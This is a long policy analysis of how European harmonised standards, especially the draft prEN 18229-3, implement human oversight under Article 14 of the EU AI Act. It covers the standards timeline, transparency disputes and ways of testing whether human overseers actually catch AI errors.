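The European Commission set out its current request for standards in *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (C(2025) 3871). The decision replaced a request from May 2023, which predated the final Act. It lists ten subjects for standards, including human oversight, and its second annex specifies what the standards must contain.

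Section 2.5 of the annex, on human oversight, has only two sentences. The first calls for specifications for human oversight, and the second requires them to cover comprehensively "all elements referred to in Article 14". Neither mentions tests, automation bias or the people who oversee the system. The section therefore leaves the standards bodies to resolve the dispute over what "effectively" means.

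The section on accuracy is more specific, as it calls for standards that require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" their accuracy metrics and levels. The software company in the hiring example would have to declare a measured accuracy for its ranking program, but section 2.5 does not expressly require a figure for how many bad rankings recruiters catch. This contrast is only weak evidence that the Commission decided against testing oversight, because it used the same two-sentence formula for oversight and robustness, and providers can hardly demonstrate robustness without tests.

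The annex also refers to specific requirements in section 2.5 for "vertical specifications", meaning rules for particular sectors or kinds of system. Section 2.5 contains none, and the reference may be left over from the 2023 request. The standards bodies may still write such rules, but they can also cover insulin pumps and hiring programs with one general text.

The annex's general requirements, which apply to all ten subjects, come closer to requiring a test. Standards must include, "where applicable", methods for verification, validation and testing, and "objectively verifiable criteria" for assessing compliance. A committee could therefore argue that no test method suits human oversight. A criterion can also be objectively verifiable without measuring anyone's performance, so a checklist test could satisfy this wording.

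The standards must also take account of the "state of the art". The Commission defines this as accepted good practice based on consolidated findings, and says it need not include research at an experimental stage. Opponents of performance tests could cite this definition, because although psychologists have planted faults in automated aids for decades, they have done so mostly in laboratories. A committee might doubt that a method used on students in a flight simulator is good practice for hiring software. Laux and Ruschemeier, who want standards to keep up with current research, would need a broader definition.

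One formal rule supports including a test of effectiveness in the standard. Each standard must contain an annex, Annex Z, that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements and identifies any relevant requirements the standard covers only partially or not at all. If Article 14 requires evidence that oversight works, a standard without such a test should declare that it covers the article only in part. A provider that followed the standard would then have no presumption of conformity for the uncovered part.

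### The Joint Research Centre's yardstick

The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief, describes what the Commission's scientists expect of each standard. The oversight standard should set clear requirements for how providers select, implement and test oversight measures, since they accept that no standard can prescribe measures for every AI system. It should also define the parameters and criteria for testing how effectively the measures prevent and minimise risks, "involving natural persons as required".

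Under a standard of this kind, the software company could decide whether to hide each score until the recruiter has read the application. But the standard would specify what to measure when testing that decision, such as the share of seeded errors that recruiters catch and the number of times they wrongly override a score. It would also specify which oversight measures need to be tested with real recruiters, such as a reminder about automation bias, and which don't, such as a stop button.

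The brief is a better basis for judging the draft than the request is, because the brief focuses the test on effectiveness. To meet the brief, a standard must go beyond listing required features and show providers how to choose their measures, what to test, how to judge the result and when to involve people.

However, the brief is not binding. The Joint Research Centre offers its points as ones the standards bodies "may consider", and the phrase "as required" leaves open when a test needs people. The Centre also proposes no pass mark. It is firmer on risk management, where it says providers should show through testing, with suitable metrics and thresholds, that their risk measures work. Human oversight is one of those measures whenever a provider relies on it to reduce a risk.

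The brief adds that a document containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. This limits the role of ISO/IEC 42105, a planned international standard that ISO/IEC (2024) describes as guidance on human oversight. JTC 21 can borrow from it, but would have to turn its advice into requirements.

### What the Commission will check

The European Commission has to assess each finished standard before citing it. It agreed on the checklist it will use with CEN and CENELEC, and described it in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. At least three of its criteria make an oversight test harder to write.

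Tests should be reproducible, but two groups of twenty recruiters will not catch exactly the same errors. To get consistent verdicts, a standard would have to fix the type of cases, the time limit and the kind of participant, and require enough participants to even out individual differences. This is possible but makes testing more expensive, and the Commission also wants standards to take into account the costs to small and medium-sized companies.

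Requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. A standard can still require the software company to test its interface with typical recruiters, because their results show how the product performs in use. A rule on how many recruiters the supermarket must employ would be harder to include.

Finally, a standard should neither interpret legal requirements nor repeat them unsuitably. Only repeating the word "effectively" would give an assessor nothing to check, but defining effective oversight as catching 80% of seeded errors might count as interpreting Article 14. It is probably safest to require each provider to set and justify its own threshold, as Article 9(8) already does for testing in general.

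### Missed deadlines and a divided draft

In slides from 2024, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 asked how it could build solid standards in two years instead of the usual three to five. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024 and missed the Commission's first deadline of April 2025. The June 2025 request gave them until 31 August, about ten weeks, and the European Parliament notes that they missed that deadline too.

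The Joint Research Centre attributes the early delays to the difficulty of agreeing on new projects and their scope. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

JTC 21 first planned to treat logging, transparency and human oversight together, and its 2024 slides listed a single "AI Trustworthiness Framework". The committee later split the topics into separate parts. Part 3, prEN 18229-3, is the draft oversight standard. The Serbian standards institute's project page from March 2026, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), still gives the scope of Part 3 as "transparency and human oversight", while the description in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* mentions only human oversight.

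The split lets national bodies object to the clauses on oversight without holding up those on logging. It also risks leaving gaps between the parts. An overseer relies on the logs to spot patterns and on the provider's instructions to understand the output, so someone has to check that the parts work together.

The public enquiry, in which national bodies collect comments on a draft, began in the summer of 2026. BSI published the British version, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 30 July. DIN (2026) published the German one on 7 August and accepted comments until 7 October. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result by early December.

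### Publishing first and answering comments later

National bodies normally vote twice on a European standard. They comment and vote on the draft during the enquiry, and after the committee revises it, they accept or reject the new text in a formal vote. In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC approved a shorter route for standards under the AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the enquiry on a draft went well, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote. JTC 21 would start preparing the next version immediately after publication and address the comments in it. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

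The announcement does not name the six drafts, so the oversight draft may not take this route. A formal vote also remains possible. The catalogue entry for another AI Act standard, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives June 2026 as the closing date of a vote on formal approval.

The shorter route could leave a weak testing clause in the standard. Suppose a draft recommends that providers test oversight with users but doesn't require it. A consumer group argues in the enquiry that the test should be compulsory and include seeded errors. The committee could make that change before the formal vote under the normal procedure, but under the shorter one, CEN and CENELEC publish the recommendation as it stands if enough national bodies approve the draft. The group then has to wait for the second version. By that time, many providers will have designed their products around the first version,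 so they will have a reason to resist a more expensive test.

CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and say they must balance speed with inclusiveness and consensus. Providers need a text well before December 2027, and for many clauses an imperfect first version is better than none, because the committee can improve it with experience. That argument is weaker for testing, because if the first version does not require providers to test their overseers, few will, and the committee will have little new data when it writes the second.

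The table shows who could still strengthen a weak testing clause.

| Stage | Who decides | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies | They vote against the draft, or approve it with comments |
| Formal vote, if there is one | National standards bodies | They reject the revised text |
| Assessment before citation | Commission | It refuses to cite the standard |
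| Formal objection after citation | Commission, if a member state or the European Parliament objects | It restricts or withdraws the citation |
| Next version | JTC 21, then the national bodies | They make the test compulsory |

Without a formal vote, the Commission's assessment becomes the main check on the standard after the public enquiry and before it takes legal effect. The Commission may also have examined the draft earlier. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in JTC 21, reported in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) that the Commission would assess every requested standard before its public enquiry. If it did so here, it could have objected to the testing clause before the enquiry began. But the Commission does not draft the standards, and says it cannot interfere with their technical content as long as they meet the legal requirements.

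### One standard finished

By October 2026 the Commission had cited one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, and the European Parliament's research service described the others as still under development. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard covers quality management systems, the internal procedures a provider uses to ensure it complies. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* gives 14 October as the start of its legal effect. A software company can use EN 18286 to organise how it plans and approves tests, but needs another source for what makes oversight effective.

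EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long the oversight standard may take. CEN and CENELEC were about to open the enquiry on EN 18286 in autumn 2025, and the Commission cited the standard about a year later. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the oversight standard around August 2027, four months before the high-risk rules start to apply to hiring systems. Skipping the formal vote would save time, but a negative enquiry or a critical assessment would use up those four months. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so it may need another extension.

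If the standards arrive too late or are inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications". It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning any, but would reconsider if it found the finished standards unsatisfactory. It also said it could issue guidance to fill gaps caused by the delay. The guidelines it has promised on the high-risk requirements had apparently not come out by early December 2026. They could settle, at least for practical purposes, whether the Commission thinks the testing duty in Article 9 extends to overseers. However, following them would not give a provider a presumption of conformity.

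### The dispute over who writes the standards

Companies that sell AI systems help to write the oversight standard and would pay for any test it requires. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, objects to this arrangement. Its *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that legislators left crucial details of the Act to standard-setting organisations. In July 2025 the group complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests.

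The Commission replied that drafting technical specifications takes industry expertise and that companies are the main users of those specifications. The point about expertise is reasonable for oversight too, since a company that has run user studies knows which tests are workable. The Commission also cited a survey begun in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

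The survey does not settle the matter, because the category of independents may include consultants, and Corporate Europe Observatory wants to know who their clients are. The Commission has no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission funds organisations that represent consumers, trade unions, small businesses and environmental groups in standardisation. The consumer organisation, ANEC, has experts in every working group of JTC 21. But the Commission acknowledges that such organisations struggle with the length and cost of the process.

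Outsiders have little chance of finding out who argued for or against an oversight test. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) says that all ongoing projects are confidential. The code of conduct also bars participants from revealing who said what in meetings without consent, unless the official minutes include it. StandICT.eu, a programme that supports European standards experts, publicly lists three of its fellows as involved in the oversight draft, two of them as convenors, but the page does not include their positions on testing.

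The legal argument is about when a standard becomes law. In a 2024 judgment, the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission reads the judgment as applying only once it has cited a standard. It says earlier drafts and minutes have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the same public interest covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

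The Commission also pointed out that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. This safeguard is weaker if CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, because even a well-founded comment may then not change the standard until its next version.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and that standards undergo a meaningful review of their substance before the Commission approves them. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions, which it does not have to follow. Her office publicised the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency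 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The EU may change its rules on standardisation. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written on behalf of the technology policy group OpenForum Europe, welcomes a Commission proposal for a new regulation. The European Parliament and the member states could use the proposal to require more openness, but probably not in time for the first version of the oversight standard.

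## What does the draft European standard ask providers to do?

The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3:2026, links oversight to risk management, sorts oversight measures into three categories and includes a clause of less than a page headed "Testing for automation bias". The clause's heading and length don't show whether providers must test people, use a particular metric or reach a threshold.

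According to the British comment page, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework. Part 3*, the draft is mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The page counts four comments but does not display them. DIN has published the draft's table of contents, without the clause text, and sells the full draft from €105.20. Earlier versions are confidential.

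The missing wording matters because European standards use certain verbs in fixed senses. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. The headings show which subjects the draft covers, but not which of these verbs a clause headed "Override" contains.

### Risk scenarios and reaction time

The main part of the draft opens with a short clause headed "Objectives", followed by one headed "Risk-management integration". The first three headings in the second clause are "Identification of risk scenarios", "Reaction timeframe" and "Selection and documentation of measures". This order makes sense because a provider cannot choose a measure before it knows what could go wrong and how quickly. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German electrical engineering association, likewise describes oversight as a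 risk control that the provider must implement and verify within its risk management system.

A separate draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers that system. It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and sets out the steps providers follow, from identifying hazards to evaluating the remaining risk. The draft, dated May 2026, still refers to Part 1 of the trustworthiness series as "Logging, transparency and human oversight", but the new version of Part 1, dated the same month, covers only logging, so a provider who followed the reference would find no oversight requirements. The committee can easily correct this before publication.

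An alert helps only if the overseer has time to notice it, read the case, decide and act before the harm occurs.

Suppose a hospital's insulin pump alerts a nurse when its software proposes an unusual dose, and delivers the dose after 20 seconds unless she cancels it. She needs 45 seconds to read the patient's recent blood values and meals, so she can't tell dangerous doses from correct ones in time. If 10 of every 100 such doses are dangerous, letting them all through harms up to 10 patients, and cancelling them all denies 90 patients a correct dose. The alert therefore adds almost no protection.

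The nurse can cancel a dose, but she cannot find out in time which doses to cancel. Because her cancel button works, an assessor could still approve the pump using Buscemi and colleagues' check on manual override, which tests whether an operator can take control at any time. Bauer argues that Article 14 requires a human who is able to override the system, not merely one who is present.

The provider has several ways to deal with the missing 25 seconds:

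- It can make the pump hold the dose until she decides. A minute's delay would rarely matter with insulin, but a delay of hours would, so the pump also needs to alert someone else if she does not respond.
- It can limit the dose that the pump may deliver without approval. This protects the patient even if nobody is available, but it also restricts correct large doses.
- It can redesign the screen so that she can read the case in 12 seconds. She would then rely on the software's choice of what to display, so the provider would have to test whether nurses still catch dangerous doses.

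More training would not be enough unless it more than halved her reading time. Reviewing doses the next morning could reveal a software fault, but too late for a patient who had already received an overdose. For this pump, holding the dose is the best starting point, because it removes the deadline without hiding any information.

The 20 seconds come from the software, and an engineer can check them with a stopwatch. To check the 45 seconds, which depend on people, the provider has to time real nurses on realistic cases. It should also look beyond the average, because if nurses take 45 seconds on average to read, many would still be reading when a 45-second window closed, with no time left to decide and press the button.

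### When nobody can intervene in time

The next heading is "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". Some systems have to act faster than people can. Software that disconnects part of an electricity grid to prevent a blackout may have only a fraction of a second to act, which is too short to wait for an engineer. The insulin pump is different, because its provider chose the 20-second limit and could remove it. A good standard would require providers to show that delay itself causes harm before they call intervention infeasible. The contents list does not show whether the draft requires this.

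Article 14 has no exception for fast systems. Its third paragraph mentions technical feasibility only as a condition on building oversight measures into the system. The basic duty to make effective oversight possible still applies, so a provider that rules out real-time intervention needs another way to fulfil it. One possibility comes from Recital 73 of the EU AI Act, which says that, where appropriate, oversight measures should guarantee that the system has built-in constraints it cannot override and that it responds to the human operator. People can then set limits in advance, even if they cannot judge each action as it happens.

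This matters most for AI agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, sending messages and running other programs. No heading in the draft mentions agents, but they still fall under Article 14 when their use is high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a legal analysis, lists the earlier combined draft on logging, transparency and oversight among the standards relevant to agents, and tells providers of agents to pay particular attention to the risk management standard.

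Suppose the software company replaces its ranking program with an agent that reads applications, compares candidates, sends rejections and books interviews. The agent takes one action per second, or 3,600 an hour. A recruiter who needs 45 seconds to review an action can review 80 an hour, about 2% of the total. Reviewing everything would take 45 recruiters working without a break, and the agent would have to wait for them.

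The company can instead sort the actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo them. The agent could read and compare applications freely but would need the recruiter's approval before sending a rejection. If 36 of the 3,600 actions are rejections, the recruiter needs 27 minutes an hour to review them. Software outside the agent's control should enforce the approval step, for instance a mail server that blocks any rejection the recruiter hasn't approved. Otherwise, a mistake by the agent could also remove the safeguard.

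Holding rejections for approval does not catch every failure. If the agent skips an application because it cannot open the file, it takes no action that needs approval, and the applicant hears nothing. With no alarm, the recruiter can easily commit an omission error. The company would need a separate check for applications without an outcome, and the recruiter would have to read some of the cases the agent had treated as routine.

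### Overload

A measure that works for one alert may fail when many arrive. The draft has a heading "Overload and conflict", which does not specify the kind of conflict. The EDPS recommends that organisations give overseers "appropriate and sufficient time for review", and simple queueing theory shows how much time review can take.

Suppose one nurse handles the alerts for a whole ward, and every pump now holds its dose until she decides. Each alert takes her 45 seconds, so she can handle at most 80 an hour. If alerts arrive at random and she is busy a share *ρ* of the time, the average wait before she opens one is 45*ρ* / (2(1 − *ρ*)) seconds. With 20 alerts an hour, *ρ* is 0.25 and the average wait is 7.5 seconds. With 60 an hour, *ρ* is 0.75 and the average wait is about 68 seconds, even though she is idle a quarter of the time. She also has patients to look after, so the real wait would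 be longer.

A provider that tested the pump with one alert at a time would therefore overestimate how fast nurses respond on a busy ward. The provider could set a maximum number of pumps per nurse in its instructions, or make the pump pass unanswered alerts to a second nurse. That maximum would depend on how often the software raises alerts, which the provider knows better than the hospital.

The last heading in this part is "Review of oversight assignments". A rule here could be useful, because a supermarket can halve its recruitment team without triggering a new conformity assessment under the Act. But the draft mainly addresses providers, and the standard cannot require the supermarket to hire anyone. The software company can tell the supermarket when to reconsider who oversees the program.

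### The three categories of measures

The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. As ordinarily understood, a retrospective reviewer examines outputs afterwards, an alert calls a person to a particular case, and a monitor watches the system as it works. The draft devotes about two pages to retrospective review and about one to each of the others.

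Retrospective review can fit Article 14. The article requires that people can oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use", which does not mean that someone must approve each output before it takes effect. The EDPS defines oversight as monitoring a system's operations, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene if necessary. A recruiter who reads last week's rejections and reopens the bad ones does all of this. This works as long as the vacancy is still open, but it fails for the insulin pump because nobody can withdraw a dose.

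Its other weakness is that it usually misses rare errors. Suppose a recruiter reads a random sample of 50 rejections and recognises every mistake in it. If 5% of all rejections are wrong, the chance that she finds at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If only one rejection in 1,000 is wrong, the chance falls to about 5%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find out that a program mishandles foreign diplomas, but it will probably miss a single applicant whose file the program confused with another.

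Alert-triggered intervention directs the overseer's attention to particular cases, so it takes far less work than reading everything. But it can correct only the errors that trigger an alert. If the hiring program makes 50 mistakes, raises alerts for 30 of them and the recruiter corrects 24 of those, 26 mistakes remain. She could have caught six of them by reading more carefully, but better training would not help with the other 20 because she was never alerted to them.

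An experiment by Bahner and colleagues suggests that alerts may also make people less watchful when no alert appears. A provider that relies on alerts should therefore measure how many errors trigger an alert, as well as how people respond to alerts.

Continuous monitoring can in principle catch errors without an alert, but it requires people to stay attentive, which is difficult when a system is usually right. It works better for a process with visible signs of trouble, such as a rising temperature, than for a list of plausible scores.

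The categories work best in combination. The software company could hold rejections that the program marks as uncertain and have a recruiter read a random sample of the rest. The company could then estimate how many errors the alerts miss and decide whether to rely on them. The headings do not show whether the draft requires such combinations or lets a provider choose one category.

### Measures left to the deployer

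Article 14 allows a provider to leave some oversight measures to the deployer. The draft has headings for the conditions for doing so, for "Limitations on residual risk" and for notifications that the deployer sets up. According to VDE, the earlier combined draft was also to cover the information for deployers in the instructions for use, including the competence their overseers need.

The heading on residual risk may be one of the most important in the draft, because a provider can make its product look safer by relying on work that other people may not do. Suppose the hiring program makes 50 errors per 1,000 applicants, and the instructions tell the supermarket to have a second recruiter read the low-ranked applications. The software company assumes this corrects 30 of the errors and reports a residual risk of 20. If the supermarket skips the second reading, the real figure is 50. A strict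 clause would limit how much of the reduction the company could count, or require it to show that the product is acceptably safe without the second reader, while a loose one would let it count all 30 as long as the instructions were clear.

Bauer expects that until late 2027, only contracts, if anything, will settle whether a system's human fallback is real. The supermarket could ask for test results before it buys the program, and the software company could make the second reading a condition of sale. Neither has a strong reason to, because rejected applicants are not a party to the contract.

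### Testing for automation bias

Clause 5.5, "Automation bias and human factors", has two parts, "Awareness of automation bias" and "Testing for automation bias". Both begin on page 21 of the draft, as does the clause on interpreting outputs, so all the text on automation bias takes up less than a page. The clause on remote biometric identification takes up about two pages.

There is too little space for a full test procedure that specifies the participants, cases, seeded errors and scoring, but a single sentence could still require providers to test representative overseers against a threshold set in advance. Or it could only recommend that providers consider whether their interface encourages over-reliance, which a company could satisfy with a meeting and a memo. The contents list is compatible with either.

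The heading still goes beyond the Commission's instructions on oversight, which mention neither automation bias nor testing. It suggests that the committee thinks providers can test for automation bias. The clause may also be fairly new. VDE's summary of the earlier draft in February 2026 did not list automation bias, although a short summary could have left it out.

CEN-CENELEC's risk management draft could supply much of the missing procedure if the clause refers to it. The draft has separate clauses on test plans, testing in real-world conditions and test reports. It defines real-world testing as temporary testing in the system's intended context, outside a laboratory or simulation, and notes that this can include a usability study and require human participants. A provider could use that framework to have recruiters work with seeded errors, but the notes do not make a study with people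 compulsory.

The same draft makes a common pass mark unlikely. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but does not specify acceptable levels. If the oversight draft takes the same approach, the software company will choose its own threshold for how many errors recruiters must catch, and an assessor will have to judge whether the company's reasons are good enough. Article 9 also leaves thresholds to the provider.

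Related definitions allow both a checklist test and a performance test. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), an earlier draft of what became EN 18286, defines effectiveness as the extent to which "planned activities are realized and planned results are achieved". For example, a checklist could confirm the planned activity of giving every recruiter a training course, but if the planned result is that recruiters catch 80% of wrong rankings, a provider applying the definition would have to measure how many they catch.

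That draft also listed real-world tests of risk controls as one way to verify measures that protect fundamental rights. It cited the risk management draft as the source of its list, but the definition of verification in the May 2026 version of the risk management draft no longer includes the list. Providers can obtain evidence through tests, inspections or document reviews. A signed training record might therefore be enough if the clause on automation bias only requires providers to "verify" that overseers are aware of the bias.

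The word "testing" appears only once in the draft's contents list, in the heading on automation bias. Other clauses may require tests under different headings, but the list has no clause devoted to testing oversight as a whole. The Joint Research Centre wanted criteria for testing how well oversight measures reduce risk, which involves more than automation bias. A test for automation bias alone could miss wrongful overrides, and it would not show whether a nurse has enough time to read a case.

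Such a clause is hard to write. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes it as a challenge even to define how well overseers must recognise automation bias or understand a system's limitations. That may explain why the clause is short, but it does not justify making it optional, because the committee could require providers to test with people and let them choose the method.

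### Interpretation, intervention and documentation

The next clause covers training material for the "designated persons", the draft's term for overseers, and support for interpreting outputs. A provider can easily produce both without helping anyone. The software company could print an explanation beside each score, and recruiters might still misread the score. It could check by asking 20 recruiters what a score of 80 means, which would be much less work than measuring how many errors they catch.

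Recital 73 goes beyond help with interpretation and calls, as appropriate, for mechanisms that guide overseers in deciding whether, when and how to intervene. A message that the program could not read part of an application would guide them better than a general reminder to be careful, because it identifies the problem and the document to open.

Clause 5.7 covers the functions that let an overseer intervene. It has separate headings for "Disregard", "Override", "Reverse" and "Safe state transition". The Act uses the first three words without defining them, but they usually describe different actions. A recruiter disregards a score if she makes her decision without it. She overrides it if she replaces it with her own rating, and reverses a rejection if she reinstates a candidate the program has already turned down.

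Reversal is the hardest to build because a system may act on an output before anyone corrects it. By the time the recruiter reinstates an applicant, the program may have sent a rejection, offered the interview to someone else and passed the result to another supermarket branch. If the function changed only the original database entry, the recruiter would see the applicant as reinstated, but the applicant would still think she had been rejected. With an agent, the provider would have to trace every later action that relied on the mistake.

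Stopping a system safely also takes more than switching it off. An agent that halts halfway may have cancelled one applicant's interview without yet booking the next, so the provider has to define which tasks the system should finish, undo or leave for a person. Stopping all insulin from the pump could become dangerous after a few hours, so the pump's safe state might be a low, fixed dose and an alarm.

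The final clause covers the instructions for use and the technical documentation, and an annex matches the draft's clauses to the Act. Test records may also matter in court. Bauer points to the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must transpose by 9 December 2026. It includes duties to disclose evidence, and lets courts presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If the provider had kept records of its tests on the pump, a hospital patient who received an overdose could therefore find them useful.

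### How an assessor could check each clause

The table sorts the main headings by the evidence that would best show whether a provider's measures work. The author, not the committee, did the sorting, based on the headings. A functional test checks the software without measuring anyone's judgement.

| Heading in the draft | Best evidence | What an assessor could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Identification of risk scenarios | Documents | A list of failures, including ones without an alert |
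| Reaction timeframe | Functional test and test of people | Time the system allows, and time overseers need |
| Selection and documentation of measures | Documents | A reason for each measure |
| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | Documents and functional test | Proof that a delay would cause harm, and limits the system cannot bypass |
| Overload and conflict | Test of people | Share of alerts handled in time at the busiest hour |
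| Review of oversight assignments | Documents | Dates and reasons for each review |
| Retrospective review measures | Test of people | Share of known errors that reviewers find |
| Alert-triggered intervention measures | Functional test and test of people | Share of errors that trigger an alert, and share of those corrected |
| Continuous monitoring measures | Test of people | Errors noticed without an alert |
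| Deployer-implemented oversight measures | Documents | Clear instructions, and the residual risk if nobody follows them |
| Awareness of automation bias | Test of people | Whether overseers can name the system's weaknesses |
| Testing for automation bias | Test of people | Share of wrong outputs that overseers accept |
| Interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools | Test of people | Whether overseers explain outputs correctly |
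| Disregard, override and reverse | Functional test | Whether the change reaches every connected system |
| Safe state transition | Functional test | Condition of the system after a stop |
| Documentation | Documents | Complete instructions and technical file |

Documents could supply some evidence for every row, since a provider can always write down that it has a measure. It could describe its alerts, name the nurse who receives them and attach her training certificate. An assessor who read only that file would have no reason to doubt the insulin pump. Testing the software as well would show that the alert appears and the cancel button works. The assessor would discover the missing 25 seconds only by timing a nurse reading the case.

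## What forms could a compliance test take?

An assessor could test human oversight with a checklist, an expert inspection, a trial before release, or monitoring while the system is in use. Checklists and inspections can reveal that oversight is likely to fail, but measuring how often it succeeds requires a trial or monitoring with seeded errors.

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum compare the two extremes, checklist tests and performance tests. Their sample checklist has three items: the overseer has been made aware of the tendency to trust AI outputs too much, has been adequately trained on the system's capacities and limitations, and has a stop button. Such a list is easy to use, but an assessor who relies on it may assume that oversight works without checking. One could also keep adding items, such as the overseer's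 skills or the maximum length of a shift.

A performance test avoids the assumption, but Langer, Lazar and Baum object that it is expensive and requires people who know how to run user studies, and that results from one setting may not hold in another. They also find it unclear how often either kind of test should be repeated.

They suggest combining the two, for instance by adding a performance test when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. But a checklist can give a clear result even when oversight is ineffective. If the software company in the hiring example has a reminder on the screen, a half-day course and a working stop button, it passes all three sample items, and nobody would ask for a test even if its recruiters missed nearly every error. It would be better to add the test when the risk assessment relies on recruiters to correct some of the program's mistakes.

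| Form of test | What it can show | What it misses | Who can run it | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | The required measures exist | Whether they work | Provider, deployer or outside assessor | When the measures change |
| Expert inspection | Something in the design or workplace prevents good oversight | How many errors overseers catch | A specialist in how people work with machines | When the interface, staffing or workload changes |
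| Trial before release | How well typical overseers perform in set conditions | Changes over months, and conditions at each customer | Provider, or a laboratory it hires | When an update changes the errors or what overseers see |
| Monitoring in use | How a deployer's own overseers perform over time | Kinds of error that nobody seeds or rechecks | Deployer, with the provider's tools | Continuously |

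### Checklists

Spain's supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a checklist tool to go with its guides to the Act. Its *Checklist manual for requirements guidelines* (2025) describes a set of spreadsheets, one for each of 12 requirements, including human oversight. A company grades every recommended measure on how difficult it seems and how mature it is. The eight maturity levels record whether the company has documented the measure, has implemented it, or considers it unnecessary, and none depends on the measure's results.

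AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, which produces wrong outputs to test future overseers. A provider that builds this mode and describes it in a manual can grade itself "Documented and Implemented", even if every recruiter who tried it accepted every planted error. The spreadsheet would record that the provider has a performance test, but not that the recruiters failed it.

The tool is meant to help companies plan their work and find gaps, such as a missing training plan, and it does that well. AESIA also recommends checking whether people have absorbed their training, and paying special attention to training when a new version of the system is released. But an assessor should not treat top grades on every item as evidence that oversight is effective.

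*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed list. The team, which included staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, broke the Act's requirements for hiring systems into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. Forty of the questions concern Article 14. One is whether overseers are "adequately trained to recognise these risks", and another is "How are override or reversal actions logged and traced?"

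Ineffective oversight could pass both. The software company could answer the first with a course outline and an attendance list. It could answer the second by describing an excellent database, even if it contained no overrides because the recruiters never looked for mistakes.

Other questions are harder to satisfy with paperwork. One requires the provider to match each risk it has identified to an oversight measure. A provider that has listed "program drops work experience from scanned applications" as a risk would have to write down a measure for it, and might realise that it has none. Open questions like this are better than tick-boxes for revealing missing measures.

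The suggested evidence is weaker than the questions. Punzi and colleagues ask which tools help overseers interpret a score, and give the output of those tools as an example of evidence. That would show that the program generates explanations, not that recruiters understand them. The questions on Article 13, which covers transparency, come closest to a performance test. Providers must explain how they verify that deployers interpret the output correctly, for example with surveys, and how they test whether the output is interpretable, for example with simulated misuse. However, a survey would mostly measure how confident recruiters feel.

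Asking providers what share of known errors representative recruiters caught, and in what conditions, would close the gap, because they could answer only by running a performance test. Providers should also have to write down their target before the test. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that a company can justify almost any arrangement as the best possible one when an audit relies on explanations given afterwards.

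### Inspecting the design and the workplace

One possible test is for an inspector to examine the product and the place where people use it, and judge whether anyone could oversee the system well there. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) provides a structure for this judgment. It argues that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power (she can do something about a risk), epistemic access (she knows what to do and when), self-control (she is in a state to do it) and fitting intentions (she wants to do it).

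The overseer must have real causal power. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. An inspector should therefore check whether an override changes the outcome. At the supermarket, he might discover that the recruiter can reinstate an applicant on her screen but the store manager receives only the program's original shortlist.

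Epistemic access means having enough knowledge of the situation to decide. Article 14(4) mentions understanding a system's output but not its input, and Sterz and colleagues point out that the input can be equally crucial. An inspector who relied only on the article's wording might not check whether the recruiter can see the original application.

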